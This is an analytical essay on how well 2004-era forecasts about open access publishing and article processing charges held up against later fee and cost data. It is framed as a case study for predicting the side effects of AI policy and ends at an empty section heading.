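# Forecasting the side effects of incentive changes: what scholarly publishing reform suggests for AI policy

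## What are second-order effects, and why is scholarly publishing a good place to study forecasts of them?

A first-order effect is the result a policy's makers want. A second-order effect, or side effect, is a change that occurs because people and firms adapt to the new incentives. For example, England's window tax, introduced in 1696, charged houses by their number of windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The tax raised revenue, as intended, but owners also bricked up windows and builders put fewer into new houses. These second-order effects left tenants in darker rooms, and the Treasury collected less than it would have from the original number of windows.

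Side effects can be welcome, and they can be predictable. When England began taxing windows in 1696, people could easily have guessed that householders would brick some up to lower their bills. It would have been harder to predict how many windows they would brick up and how quickly, which is usually what a lawmaker needs to know. Governments now writing rules for AI companies need the same kind of estimate, but most of their rules are too new for anyone to check predictions against results. Scholarly publishing has a longer record. Between 1999 and 2004, both supporters of free online access to research papers and people who doubted it would work wrote down their expectations, which can now be compared with more than twenty years of outcomes.

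### Merton's five causes

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 essay by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw.

Merton's first cause is ignorance. People act on partial knowledge, which he did not think foolish, since finding things out takes time and money that they may need for something else. The second is error, where people have the facts but reason badly from them, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again after circumstances have changed. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the direct result so badly that they never consider what else might follow. The fourth is basic values, since a person who acts on principle may not weigh consequences at all. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose discipline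 and thrift produced wealth that later weakened the discipline. His last cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behavior it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, but the prediction helped spur them to organize, and their unions slowed the impoverishment.

Of these causes, ignorance tends to make everyone miss a side effect, while interest and values tend to make only one side miss it. A publisher that depends on subscriptions, for example, has much more reason to look for flaws in a rival business model than in its own. A debate between opposed parties may therefore help us tell the causes apart. Self-defeating predictions are hard to score afterwards. If a critic warns that a reform will lower standards, and the reformers tighten their standards in response, the forecast turns out wrong even though the warning was useful.

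### How a journal makes its money

A researcher who finishes a study writes a paper and sends it to a journal, which pays nothing for it. An editor, usually another academic, asks a few specialists to review the manuscript, mostly for free. The editor then accepts the paper, asks for changes or rejects it, based on their advice. The publisher organizes this process, prepares the text, puts it online and, traditionally, sells subscriptions to university libraries. Researchers read the journal through their library and seldom learn what it costs.

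Much of this unpaid labor predates the companies that profit from it. Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (2025), trace it to the scientific societies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, whose members reviewed papers as volunteers. When commercial publishers moved into primary research after the Second World War, they copied the practice and saw no need to pay reviewers. Two of them, Elsevier and Pergamon Press, founded journals in new disciplines and sold them to institutions, which could afford more than individual readers could. The number of journals worldwide grew from about 10,000 in 1950 to 62,000 by 1980. Universities came to hire and promote researchers largely on their publications, so researchers had to publish regardless of the terms.

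A market like this does little to hold prices down. The people who choose the journals do not pay for them, and the libraries that pay cannot switch to a cheaper supplier, because a chemist who needs one journal cannot make do with another. *The Serials Crisis* (Panitch and Michalak, 2005) reports that the price per subscription at large North American research libraries rose by 215% between 1986 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 68%. After inflation, the price of a subscription nearly doubled. The libraries' total spending on subscriptions rose by 260%, but the number of subscriptions rose by only 14%. In 2004 the average art journal cost a large university library $136 a year, and the average chemistry journal cost $2,695. The most expensive subscription at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where Panitch and Michalak were librarians, was a set of six titles that Elsevier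 sold as *Brain Research* for $23,396.

The way libraries adapted was itself a second-order effect. To keep the science journals, they put cheaper humanities titles at risk, and they stopped increasing their purchases of scholarly books even as publishers released more of them. University presses, which depend on those purchases, came under financial strain, though no journal publisher had set out to hurt them.

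Librarians called this the serials crisis. By the late 1990s, people were also complaining that universities paid for papers twice, first through the salaries and laboratories behind them and again to buy them back. Meanwhile, the internet had made an extra copy of an article almost free.

### What the reformers proposed

In December 2001 the Open Society Institute, the philanthropic network George Soros founded, called a meeting of reformers in Budapest. Sixteen people signed the resulting statement, the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*, dated February 14, 2002. It defines open access as free availability on the public internet, with permission to read, copy, distribute, search and reuse papers without "financial, legal, or technical barriers" other than those of getting online. Most people have since used the term more loosely, to mean that anyone can read research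 papers online for free, whether or not they may also reuse them.

The declaration recommends two routes. One is self-archiving, in which authors place a free copy of their paper in a public repository and the journal carries on as before. The copy may be the version that reviewers have approved or a preprint, a paper that its author makes public before peer review. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) treats preprints as an exception to the initiative's main aim of free access to reviewed work, and argues that they mislead nobody as long as they are labelled as preprints.

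The second route is a new kind of journal that charges readers nothing and so needs other funding. The declaration suggests research funders, universities, endowments, "friends of the cause" and sales of add-ons, and lists the researchers themselves last. Yet fees on authors soon became the center of the argument, and by January 2005 Panitch and Michalak could describe them as the most common model. People in 2004 called this the author-pays model, in which fees on authors replace subscriptions. The fee is now usually called an article processing charge, or APC, and the journal normally collects it when it accepts the paper. The name "author-pays" was always slightly misleading, since the money often comes from the author's grant or university.

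A gold journal makes every paper in it open access. Many charge APCs, though some run on subsidies instead. A hybrid journal sells subscriptions but makes individual papers open access for a fee.

Nearly every prediction about side effects, hopeful or gloomy, starts from a difference in how publishers earn money. A subscription publisher earns it when libraries decide they cannot do without a journal, while a publisher funded by article processing charges (APCs) earns it each time it accepts a paper.

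The main reforms came over more than thirty years:

- 1991: The physicist Paul Ginsparg starts arXiv, a server on which physicists share preprints.
- 2002: The Budapest declaration gives open access its name and its two strategies.
- 2004: The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Publication of Report* (2004) announces the findings of a seven-month inquiry in the UK. The committee wants every university to run a free repository and public funders to require that researchers use it. It also wants the research councils to set up funds for author fees, as an experiment.
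- 2018: A group of mostly European research funders announces Plan S, which requires immediate open access to the papers they pay for.
- 2025: The US National Institutes of Health begins to require free public copies of the papers it funds as soon as journals publish them.

### Why the case suits the question

Old predictions are usually hard to check because nobody wrote them down, or because only the people who turned out to be right did. The British inquiry recorded testimony from both sides within weeks. On March 1, 2004, the committee heard from Blackwell, Wiley, Nature Publishing Group and Reed Elsevier, which all depended largely on subscriptions. A week later, its witnesses included two open access publishers, BioMed Central and the Public Library of Science, along with Oxford University Press, Institute of Physics Publishing and the trade body for learned society publishers. Librarians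 and academics testified in April, and government departments and funders in May. Peter Suber, a philosopher who had signed the Budapest declaration, then circulated the committee's conclusions. He noted in *Summary and excerpts from the UK report* (Suber, 2004) that they include the committee's replies to the major arguments in the testimony.

The witnesses' interests were also clear. BioMed Central sold the author-pays model, and its publisher, Jan Velterop, had also signed the Budapest declaration. Libraries wanted to pay less. Learned societies had mixed interests, because many spend journal income on their members. Trueblood and colleagues describe one, the Psychonomic Society, whose later partnership with Springer Nature paid for annual conferences with no registration fee. A reader can therefore ask whether each prediction merely reflected the predictor's financial interests.

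At least one forecaster, the UK's Office of Fair Trading, did not sell journals. In 2002 the Office, then the country's competition regulator, finished a year-long inquiry into the journal market. *Libraries dismayed at journals inquiry findings* (Davis, 2002) reported that the regulator thought many commercial science journals overly profitable but saw no need to investigate further. The regulator expected electronic publishing and free-access projects to bring the market under control, and used that forecast as a reason to do nothing.

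The outcomes can be measured, since anyone can look up what a journal charges, how many papers it publishes and how many it later retracts. As a baseline, Panitch and Michalak note that the Directory of Open Access Journals listed just over 1,400 titles in January 2005. Two decades is also long enough for slow adaptations to show, such as the founding of new companies or a change in where researchers send their work.

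The case also has weaknesses. Many of the predictions were conditional forecasts, claims about what would happen if a stated policy were adopted, and for years governments did not adopt it. According to Times Higher Education's *UK government accused of 'kowtowing' to industry in scientific publications debate* (2004), the committee complained that ministers had endorsed much of its report in principle but had not agreed to carry out any of the main recommendations. A mixture of subscriptions, APCs and repositories developed instead. Because journals never all charged authors, it would be unfair to mark a forecast of what would happen if they did as simply true or false. Other things changed over the same years, including the volume of research and the use of citation counts in hiring, and they would have altered publishing under any business model. A rise in bad papers after 2004 is therefore,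 on its own, weak evidence that author fees caused it.

### How to judge a prediction

We can learn much more from an old forecast by asking five questions about it than by only judging it right or wrong. The window tax can illustrate these questions.

1. Was the direction right? Windows became fewer.
2. Was the size right? A forecast of a few bricked-up attics differs from one of whole dark streets.
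3. Was the timing right? Owners can brick up a window in a week, while a new style of house takes decades to spread.
4. Was the mechanism right? Someone who expected fewer windows because glass would become dearer would have been right by luck.
5. Did the forecaster name the right party? Owners of old houses and builders of new ones both responded to the tax, and a rule aimed at one would have missed the other.

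The questions about mechanism and party matter most to anyone who wants to apply a lesson in another field, because a correct account of who would respond to an incentive, and how, might also hold there. A lucky guess about the direction of an effect provides no such guidance.

The Budapest FAQ says, "On the open-access model, journal costs will drop." The direction is clear, and the FAQ explains that journals would save money by publishing only online and by no longer managing subscribers or locking out everyone else. But it sets no date. A bigger problem is that "costs" could mean what a publisher spends to produce an article or what universities pay for it. The FAQ switches between the two meanings within a couple of sentences, and one can fall without the other. Modern forecasters avoid this problem by fixing a resolution criterion in advance, an observable fact that decides whether the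 forecast came true. Without one, deciding requires some judgment. Other statements from the period are even harder to judge. When the committee's report came out, Vitek Tracz, whose company owned BioMed Central, told the Science Media Centre that it was "the point of no return", a claim that no price or count of journals could settle.

A warning of risk deserves less credit than a flat forecast that could have failed. In a passage that The Living Library reproduced, a later UK inquiry saw "a significant risk" that the government's open access policy would prolong the faults of the publishing market. It gave no probability, size or date, so the warning will look prescient if the faults persist but can't be proved wrong by their disappearance. Such a warning is still useful because it can direct attention to a possible problem, and it deserves credit for any mechanism or party it names correctly.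 The 2004 committee was even more cautious about the effect on learned societies and about the "free rider" problem, in which companies that read many papers but publish few would pay almost nothing once authors were charged. It in effect said that it did not know the answer on either point, and asked for further experiments.

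## Did charging authors make publishing cheaper, as advocates predicted?

The Budapest FAQ's prediction that journal costs would drop combines two claims, that each paper would cost less to publish and that publishers would pass the saving on. In 2004 the subscription publishers mostly disputed the first claim, but it has held up fairly well, and much better than the second.

### What advocates expected to save

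The Budapest Open Access Initiative declared in 2002, citing experiments it did not name, that the overall costs of open access were "far lower than the costs of traditional forms of dissemination". Its FAQ cites an estimate that journals took in an average of $4,000 from subscriptions and licenses for every article they published. The FAQ puts the cost of peer review, the main expense of an open access journal, at $200 to $500. Universities would therefore need no new money, since they could redirect what they already spent and probably have some left over.

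That comparison makes open access look cheaper than it is. The $4,000 is a publisher's whole income per article, including profit, while the $200 to $500 covers only one expense. An open access journal also has to employ staff, run a website and maintain an archive.

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, paid for a more careful estimate. Its consultants, SQW, estimated that publishing a paper in a good- to high-quality journal cost $2,750 with subscriptions and $1,950 with author fees. Most of the 29% difference arose because a journal that is free to read has no subscriptions to manage, no licenses to negotiate and little to sell. Dropping the printed edition accounted for only part of the saving. The trust's press release, *New report reveals open access could reduce cost of scientific publishing* (April 29, 2004), rounds the saving to "as much as 30%" and quotes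 its director, Mark Walport, calling the result "a win-win situation". The trust did not expect to save money itself, since it calculated that open access would add about 1% to the cost of the research it funded.

Advocates thought even a very selective journal could keep its publication fee low. Times Higher Education's *Everyone's a winner*, a May 2004 article arguing for open access, proposes charging £100 for each submission. A journal that rejects 80% of manuscripts receives five for every one it publishes, so it would collect £500 in submission fees per published paper. The publication fee could then fall to £330.

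All these figures are publishers' costs. Lower costs reduce what universities pay only if something stops publishers from keeping the savings. In *Submission to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's Inquiry*, Velterop (2004) argued on behalf of BioMed Central that competition would do this. He wrote that readers and libraries have no choice of supplier, but authors do, because in most fields several journals might accept a finished manuscript. If authors paid, price could influence where they submitted, and the result would be "a functioning competitive market with its natural effect of price moderation".

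Two other passages in the same document count against this argument. Velterop asked the government to include enough money in every research grant for "any reasonable article processing charges", so the author who chose the journal would be spending someone else's money. He also wrote that researchers crowd toward a few journals with high impact factors (the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive) because the people who assess them look at that number. He recommended that universities stop judging researchers this way, but only as a way to speed up open access, and he did not make his forecast about prices depend on it.

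### What the publishers and skeptics replied

Elsevier, the largest journal publisher, estimated in *Elsevier's comments on evolutions in scientific, technical and medical publishing* (2004) that the highest fee any open access publisher then charged, $1,500, covered only 40 to 60% of the cost of publishing an article to the standard researchers were used to. It based its calculations on a cost of $3,750 per article, a figure from guidelines by the Open Society Institute, which had convened the Budapest meeting. Elsevier said this figure matched the average across its own journals, which numbered about 1,800. It concluded that good open access journals would need either permanent subsidies or much higher fees, though it acknowledged that costs might fall as online-only publishers grew.

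Richard Charkin, chief executive of Nature's owner, Macmillan, gave the parliamentary inquiry a far higher figure. He said a paper in Nature would cost £10,000 to £30,000 under an author-pays model. Mantell, who covered the hearing for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted him as saying this "would be unaffordable to most research scientists". The cost would be so high because editors at a very selective journal spend most of their time on papers they will reject, and fees from the few they accept would have to cover all of that work.

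Publishers gave different estimates of what an article cost them. According to Information Today, Robert Campbell of Blackwell told the committee that an article cost his company about $2,240, and Charkin said that ordinary academic journals in his group cost about the same. Both figures were below the $2,750 that Wellcome's consultants had estimated for a subscription journal. Elsevier's chief executive put his company's costs at $3,000 to $10,000.

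*Why authors won't be Wellcome*, a 2004 letter in Times Higher Education, questioned whether charging authors would reduce administrative costs. It argued that journals would still need sales staff to negotiate with institutions and would have to invoice researchers all over the world, while universities would have to authorize and process the payments. The total could be as high as under subscriptions, or higher.

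The publishing consultant Joseph Esposito made an argument that bears on Velterop's claim that authors would compare prices, though he was writing about the Wellcome report. In *Wellcome Trust report*, a message to a librarians' mailing list, Esposito (2004) complained that the report had left out "good will", the value of an established name. A hamburger and a McDonald's hamburger, he wrote, are "totally different economic entities". He argued that authors choose one journal over another because of its name, and that an author who leaves an established journal for a new one bears most of the burden of the move. Esposito made no forecast about fees, but if he was right about how authors choose, a cheap journal would have trouble taking papers from an expensive one with a better name.

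Fred Friend, a librarian at University College London, was one of the advocates and had signed the Budapest declaration. In a discussion of how much of Wellcome's 30% was due to going online, he asked why publishers had not offered libraries a 30% discount, "or even a 25% discount", for giving up print. He suspected that they were keeping the saving. His question was about subscription publishers, but it applies equally to publishers that charge authors.

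### How much the fees have come to

Nobody publishes the world's total spending on author fees, so researchers have to estimate it. Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026) collected price lists covering 12,540 journals for *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*. For each year, they multiplied each journal's fee by the number of research papers it published for that fee. They counted every paper in gold journals, but only those papers in hybrid journals that OpenAlex, a free index of research literature, classifies as open access.

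Authors and institutions paid an estimated $15.08 billion between 2019 and 2025, or $16.22 billion in 2025 prices. Annual spending, also in 2025 prices, rose from $0.93 billion to $3.74 billion. Elsevier, Springer Nature, MDPI, Wiley and Frontiers received 87% of the 2025 total.

These are list prices, and many authors pay less. Matthias and colleagues cite a comparison in which list prices were on average 20% above what institutions reported paying. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (Haustein, Schares and colleagues, 2024), gives examples of how much discounts vary. MDPI's ranged from 15% in its most established journals to 100% in new or humanities ones. Frontiers reported $22.9 million in fee support, equal to 6.9% of the team's spending estimate for the company in 2022. While using list prices overstates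 spending, leaving out Taylor & Francis understates it. Taylor & Francis is one of the biggest publishers, but it is not among the 14 studied because it does not publish a downloadable price list. Two members of the team also have a financial interest in litigation over fees against four of the publishers, though the data and code are public.

A cautious reader might subtract a fifth from the total to allow for discounts. The growth rate is more reliable, because a discount that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect it.

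### More papers or higher prices?

Spending on author fees roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, mostly because more papers carried a fee. The number of such papers rose to 3.38 times its 2019 level, while spending after inflation rose to 4.03 times. Real spending per paper therefore rose by about 19% (4.03 / 3.38 = 1.19). If that figure had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2025 bill would have been about $3.1 billion. The growth in papers therefore accounts for roughly $2.2 billion of the $2.8 billion increase, and the higher average fee for the other $0.6 billion.

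Higher journal prices account for only part of the 19% increase. The average also rose because open access papers in hybrid journals cost more than those in gold journals, and their number grew faster, by 427% compared with 196%. Spending per paper rose by about 18% in gold journals and 5% in hybrid ones.

The records are also uneven. They include Oxford University Press and De Gruyter only from 2021, and they cover only Sage's gold journals in 2019 and only its hybrid journals in 2025. These gaps inflate the growth in both papers and spending, but should affect their ratio less. Oxford, for instance, accounts for only 3% of the 2025 total. The five largest publishers, which have complete records, differ a lot from one another.

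| Publisher | Growth in fee-bearing papers, 2019–2025 | Growth in real spending | Change in real spending per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 628% | 638% | +1% |
| Springer Nature | 172% | 212% | +15% |
| MDPI | 145% | 263% | +48% |
| Wiley | 324% | 340% | +4% |
| Frontiers | 162% | 171% | +4% |
| All 14 publishers | 238% | 303% | +19% |

Elsevier's income from fees grew from about $136 million to more than $1 billion, while its average fee barely rose after adjusting for inflation. MDPI, which initially charged low fees, is the only large publisher where higher fees contributed nearly as much to income growth as higher volume.

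Much of the tripling in fee-bearing papers reflects a shift from subscriptions to author fees, not researchers writing more. Every hybrid paper appeared in a journal that could have published it behind a subscription instead. Some of the remaining growth may reflect the pressure on publishers to accept more papers when each one brings in money.

A real increase of 19% in six years is about 3% a year. During the serials crisis, the price per subscription at large North American libraries rose about 3.8% a year faster than inflation, based on figures that Panitch and Michalak reported for 1986 to 2003. The comparison is loose because a subscription and a published paper are different goods, but someone who had taken Velterop's "price moderation" seriously would have expected a wider gap between the two rates.

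### The 2004 estimates in today's money

The $1,950 that Wellcome's consultants calculated is equivalent to roughly $3,300 in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2005 and 2018 and 26% between 2019 and 2025. With an allowance of 2 to 3% for each of the two years this leaves out, $1 in 2004 is worth about $1.70 in 2025.

| Estimate or fee in 2004 | Amount then | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
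| Highest open access fee, according to Elsevier | $1,500 | $2,550 |
| Wellcome's cost per paper, author fees | $1,950 | $3,300 |
| Wellcome's cost per paper, subscriptions | $2,750 | $4,700 |
| Elsevier's cost per paper | $3,750 | $6,400 |
| Nature's cost per paper, low end | $17,927 | $30,500 |

Matthias and colleagues report that in 2025 the median gold journal listed a fee of $2,160 and the median hybrid journal $3,550. Weighting each journal by the number of papers it publishes gives a fee for a typical paper of about $2,900 in gold journals and $3,810 in hybrid ones.

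The typical gold paper now costs its payer about 12% less than Wellcome's estimate of what it would cost to produce. The fee includes the publisher's profit, so production must cost even less, unless publishers are covering losses with other income. The comparison may not be fair, because Wellcome's figure was for good to high-quality journals and the median gold journal may not be one. The best test is probably the three publishers in the sample that have no subscription income. The typical paper cost $2,380 at PLOS (the Public Library of Science), $3,140 at MDPI and $3,800 at Frontiers. Only Frontiers is above $3,300. Wellcome's $1,950 was a good forecast of what it takes to run a journal on fees, and if anything a little high.

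Elsevier's claim has held up poorly, and the main evidence is its own price list. The list price for a typical paper in an Elsevier gold journal was $2,120 in 2025. That is about $1,250 in 2004 money, less than the $1,500 that Elsevier had said would leave a publisher 40 to 60% short. Elsevier might reply that its gold journals share editors' software and a website with its subscription journals, or that they reject fewer papers. Costs may also have fallen with scale, as the company had said was possible. But Elsevier has expanded its gold business almost sevenfold in six years, which it would be unlikely to do if every paper lost money.

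Elsevier's prediction that fees would rise substantially was more accurate. European institutions paid an average of €858 per paper in 2005 and more than €1,600 in 2018. Inflation alone would have raised the fee to only between €1,046 and €1,100. Elsevier expected the increase because publishers would have to cover their technology and editorial costs. But typical fees are now well below Elsevier's estimate of those costs, so something else probably drove the increase.

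Nature's fee is harder to interpret. It was €9,500 when Nature first offered open access, as Kwon's *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing* reported in November 2020. It has since risen by 14% to €10,850 ($12,850 or £9,390), according to Manusights' guide for authors, *Nature APC and Open Access*. That is below Charkin's range of £10,000 to £30,000, even before adjusting for 22 years of inflation. He could still be right about costs, because Nature is a hybrid journal. Subscriptions still pay for much of what its editors do, and authors can publish there for free if they leave the paper behind the paywall. The hybrid model also leaves untested his prediction that the author-pays model would force Nature to lower its standards. He may have been right that most scientists could not afford such a fee themselves, but many do not have to, because agreements with their institutions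 cover it, according to Manusights. Still, $12,850 is almost four times Wellcome's estimate in today's dollars, so competition does not seem to have moderated the fee.

### Why authors did not shop around

A biologist might have to choose between a journal that charges $2,000 and a better-known one that charges $3,500. Velterop's market works if she sometimes chooses the cheaper journal because of the $1,500 difference.

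The biologist usually does not pay the fee herself. Springer Nature's page *What is an APC and what are authors paying for?* tells authors that they can have the invoice sent to their institution or funder, and Nature Portfolio describes this as the typical arrangement. How much she cares about the price depends on where the money comes from. If the fee comes out of her own grant, choosing the cheaper journal leaves her $1,500 for experiments. If it comes from a university fund, or from a transformative agreement that her library has already paid for, the cheaper journal saves her nothing. Velterop asked for payment by third parties because researchers could not be expected to find the fees themselves. His request was reasonable, but third-party payment removed much of the price pressure that his forecast relied on.

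The author, on the other hand, gets all the benefit of publishing in the better-known journal, which may help her get a job or her next grant. Esposito's point about brands applies here, and a high fee can even make the journal more attractive, because researchers who know little about a journal may take its price as a sign of its standing. Very low fees, of around $100, are associated with journals suspected of skipping peer review, so a publisher that cuts its price too far risks looking disreputable.

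In most markets, high prices attract a rival that sells the same thing for less. A new journal cannot easily do this because it can copy an established journal's website and peer review process, but not its reputation. Velterop himself pointed out that a new journal needs at least three years to get an impact factor, and that authors are right to worry about publishing in a journal without one. He had seen that articles are not interchangeable for readers, and journals turned out not to be very interchangeable for authors either.

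A publisher that lowers its fee gains few papers and earns less on those it would have published anyway. Raising the fee drives few papers away, so the sensible policy is to charge as much as authors will pay for the journal's reputation.

*Article Processing Charge Hyperinflation and Price Insensitivity* (Khoo, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that authors behave this way. Khoo followed 319 journals from four publishers funded by fees (BioMed Central, Frontiers, MDPI and Hindawi). Between 2012 and 2018, the journals' average fee rose by $396, from $1,255 to $1,651, while US inflation would have added only $151. The number of papers they published more than doubled over the same period, from 58,007 to 127,528. In Khoo's statistical model, every extra $15 to $20 on a journal's fee was associated with one more paper a year.

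A journal that gets its first impact factor tends to receive more submissions and to raise its fee, so both can rise without either causing the other. Khoo's model does not separate these effects, so his figures don't show that authors prefer to pay more. They do make it unlikely that authors were leaving in large numbers when prices rose.

Khoo also looked for journals that went from charging authors nothing to charging a fee, where a reaction should be easiest to see. Both eLife and Royal Society Open Science introduced fees four to five years after launch and kept growing. He then compared nine subscription journals that switched to open access with a fee and eight that switched without one. He found no significant difference in how their output changed, but 17 journals are too few to rule out a modest effect, and he had excluded two others whose output had risen very sharply after they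 began charging.

Two findings count in Velterop's favor. His company raised its fees by only 17% between 2012 and 2018, not much above inflation, while MDPI's rose by 220% from a low base. Authors also respond to price when they can publish in the same journal for free. More than 95% of authors in hybrid journals, by a 2016 estimate that Khoo cites, chose not to pay for open access. Khoo suggests that authors consider whether they can pay at all and, if they can, give little thought to how much. That would explain why fees deter researchers without funding but do so little to keep prices down for the others.

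The 2025 data fit this account. Matthias and colleagues found that at all five of the largest publishers, the typical paper appeared in a journal that charged more than the publisher's median. The gap was widest at MDPI, where the median list price of a gold journal was $1,450 but the median paper cost $3,140. PLOS and the American Chemical Society were exceptions, with papers clustered in their cheaper gold journals. Across the market as a whole, though, competition was not pulling papers toward low fees. Either authors went to the more expensive journals, or publishers raised prices at the journals authors already wanted.

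### What happened to the expected saving

The Budapest signers were right that the cost per paper would fall. Subscription journals earned $4,000 per article in 2002, which is about $7,000 in today's money, and a gold paper at $2,900 costs less than half of that. "Far lower" is a fair description of that drop, though the price is well above the $200 to $500 that the FAQ suggested for the main expense.

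But for the whole system to save money, universities also had to stop paying the $7,000. The Budapest plan was to redirect subscription money to fees, and Wellcome's 30% saving came mostly from no longer having to sell subscriptions. A publisher of hybrid journals still sells subscriptions, so it keeps its subscription managers, license negotiators and system for locking out non-subscribers, and it also needs staff to bill for open access. The skeptic's letter to Times Higher Education about sales forces and invoices described this arrangement well, although it was meant to criticize journals funded entirely by fees.

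Of the $15.08 billion in fees paid from 2019 to 2025, $5.06 billion went to hybrid journals, which were still selling subscriptions. Annual hybrid fees reached $1.34 billion in 2025, five and a half times their 2019 level after adjusting for inflation. Some of that money may have replaced subscription payments, because transformative agreements combine the two in one contract and seldom specify how much is for each. The fee data are therefore not enough to determine whether universities now pay more or less in total than they would have without open access, or by how much.

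Wellcome's consultants estimated a 30% saving if all journals gave up subscriptions at once. That has never happened, so the estimate could still be correct as a statement about costs. But in its press release, the trust presented the 30% as money that open access could save, which required publishers to charge roughly what a paper cost them. Wellcome had itself complained of profits of up to 40% under subscriptions, yet it gave no reason why the same companies would settle for less from authors. Velterop's answer, that authors would go elsewhere, was the weakest part of the case.

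## Who ended up paying, and who gained?

Replacing subscriptions with author fees moves costs from the institutions that read research to the ones that produce it, even if the total stays the same. A drug company whose chemists read thousands of papers and publish a few dozen would save money, while a university with many productive laboratories would pay more. In 2004 several people tried to work out who would gain and who would lose.

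### The forecasts of 2004

Elsevier made the most precise forecast. According to *Elsevier's comments on evolutions in scientific, technical and medical publishing*, Britain accounted for 3.3% of the world's spending on journal subscriptions but wrote 5% of all articles. If authors paid instead of subscribers, Britain's government, foundations, universities and researchers could therefore pay 30 to 50% more in total. Productive universities such as Cambridge and Imperial College London would be among the losers, while some companies would pay a tenth or less of their existing subscription bill.

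The top of that range follows from the two shares alone. If the world spent as much on journals as before and every article cost the same, Britain's share of the bill would rise from 3.3% to 5%, so it would pay 52% more. If open access also saved the 29% that Wellcome's consultants expected, Britain would pay only about 8% more. Elsevier's forecast about Britain therefore depended heavily on its other claim, that open access would save little.

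The House of Commons committee accepted the general point, warning in the conclusions that Suber circulated that publishing would lose much of the money that companies paid. It also warned that Britain would put itself "at a financial disadvantage internationally" if it alone required researchers to use author-pays journals. But the committee expected costs to be shared more fairly worldwide, since countries that did more research would pay more. It thought author fees would be "extremely advantageous" to researchers in developing countries, who could keep up with research elsewhere and would find the fees less of a burden than subscriptions.

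The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science and itself a journal publisher, worried that authors without grants might have nobody to pay for them to publish. It also worried about learned societies that relied partly on subscription income.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, thought the argument about fees was a distraction. In *Written evidence for UK Select Committee's Inquiry into Scientific Publications*, Harnad (2003) counted about 600 open access journals out of 24,000. They published about 75,000 of the year's 2.5 million articles, or 3%, and he expected "a long, long wait" for the other journals to convert. He wanted funders and universities to require self-archiving first.

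He gave his reasons in Harnad (2004), *Re: UK Select Committee Inquiry into Scientific Publication*, a message sent nine days before the committee reported. He argued that a British law could bind British researchers but had little power over foreign journals, most of which published few British articles or none. A deposit requirement could start at once, and he cited a survey in which the vast majority of authors said they would comply willingly. Other countries would soon copy it. He also predicted that, as a side effect, the 17% of journals that did not yet allow self-archiving would come under pressure to allow it. Elsevier's warning about the cost to Britain would not apply, because authors could keep publishing in subscription journals without paying.

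The committee recommended both routes, but for several years the government adopted neither.

### Free to read, expensive to publish

The committee's forecast was right about readers in developing countries. A doctor in Malawi can now read any gold journal without a subscription. The gain in the poorest countries was smaller than it might seem, because publishers already gave institutions there free or cheap access through schemes such as HINARI, which the committee praised.

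The committee's forecast did badly on the effects on authors. It compared the fees with subscription rates, as if the same person faced both. But universities pay for subscriptions, and a researcher whose university cannot afford one may still publish in the journal for free. Once the journal charges authors, that researcher has to find the money. The typical gold open-access fee of about $2,900 is more than many scientists in low-income countries earn in a month.

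The committee foresaw that donors and publishers would have to adapt their schemes, and both did. Most large publishers now waive the fee in gold journals for authors in the poorest countries and halve it for those in a second group of countries. Middle-income countries such as Brazil and South Africa generally fall outside both groups. Researchers there may get a discount on request, but they cannot count on it when choosing a journal.

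Elsevier unintentionally created a good test of fee waivers when it launched "mirror" journals, which were open access versions of existing titles with the same editors and review standards. In 2021, Audrey Smith and colleagues compared more than 37,000 articles from these pairs. The open access articles came from a narrower range of countries than the paywalled ones, and none of those in mirror journals had a lead author in a low-income country, although such authors could have applied for a waiver. Authors in those countries write few papers for journals of this kind, and some may have avoided the mirrors because they were new. Still, the result suggests that offering a waiver does little to attract authors.

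So the committee correctly predicted the direction of the change for readers but not for many authors, and it didn't say how large the change would be or when it would happen. Its claim about fairness also overlooked who would lose. Fees that rise with research output shift costs from countries that buy a lot of research and publish little to countries that publish a lot relative to what they buy. Elsevier had noticed that Britain was in the second group. Middle-income countries whose universities are growing faster than their library budgets are in that group too, and they have much less money than Britain.

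The Royal Society correctly predicted that authors without funding would lose out, and why. Hybrid journals reduced the harm, because authors who cannot pay can still publish behind the paywall, though fewer people will read their papers. These journals also let learned societies keep their subscription income for longer than the Royal Society's warning implied.

### Britain goes first

In 2012 a working group chaired by the sociologist Janet Finch advised the British government to make publishing in open access and hybrid journals the main route to open access, and to pay the publication fees with public money. The group expected a fee of about £1,500 to £2,000 and an extra cost of £50 million to £60 million a year during the transition. The government agreed, and the research councils began giving universities grants for these fees.

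The 2012 fee forecast of £1,500 to £2,000 has held up well. Adjusted for inflation, that range is roughly £2,150 to £2,900 in 2025. Based on figures from Matthias and colleagues, the list price for a typical paper was about £2,200 in gold journals and £2,900 in hybrid ones. The group had an advantage over the 2004 forecasters because by 2012 it could look at what publishers were charging.

The transition was less successful. Britain paid to make its own papers free for the world while its libraries still paid to read everyone else's. The 2004 committee had warned about this, although it was thinking of a rule that would force authors to publish in author-pays journals. Because the Finch policy also covered hybrid fees, a university could pay the same publisher twice, once to subscribe to a journal and again to publish its own staff's papers in it.

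Nobody can fully check Elsevier's estimate of 30 to 50%, because it assumed a world without subscriptions. The estimate was right about the direction, and the observation that Britain writes more than its share of papers was also correct. But Britain's extra spending after 2012 came mainly from running two systems at once, which Elsevier's calculation left out. Elsevier was also one of the companies that received money under both systems. Corporate readers got only part of the predicted windfall, since companies still need subscriptions to read paywalled papers.

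### Temporary contracts that became permanent

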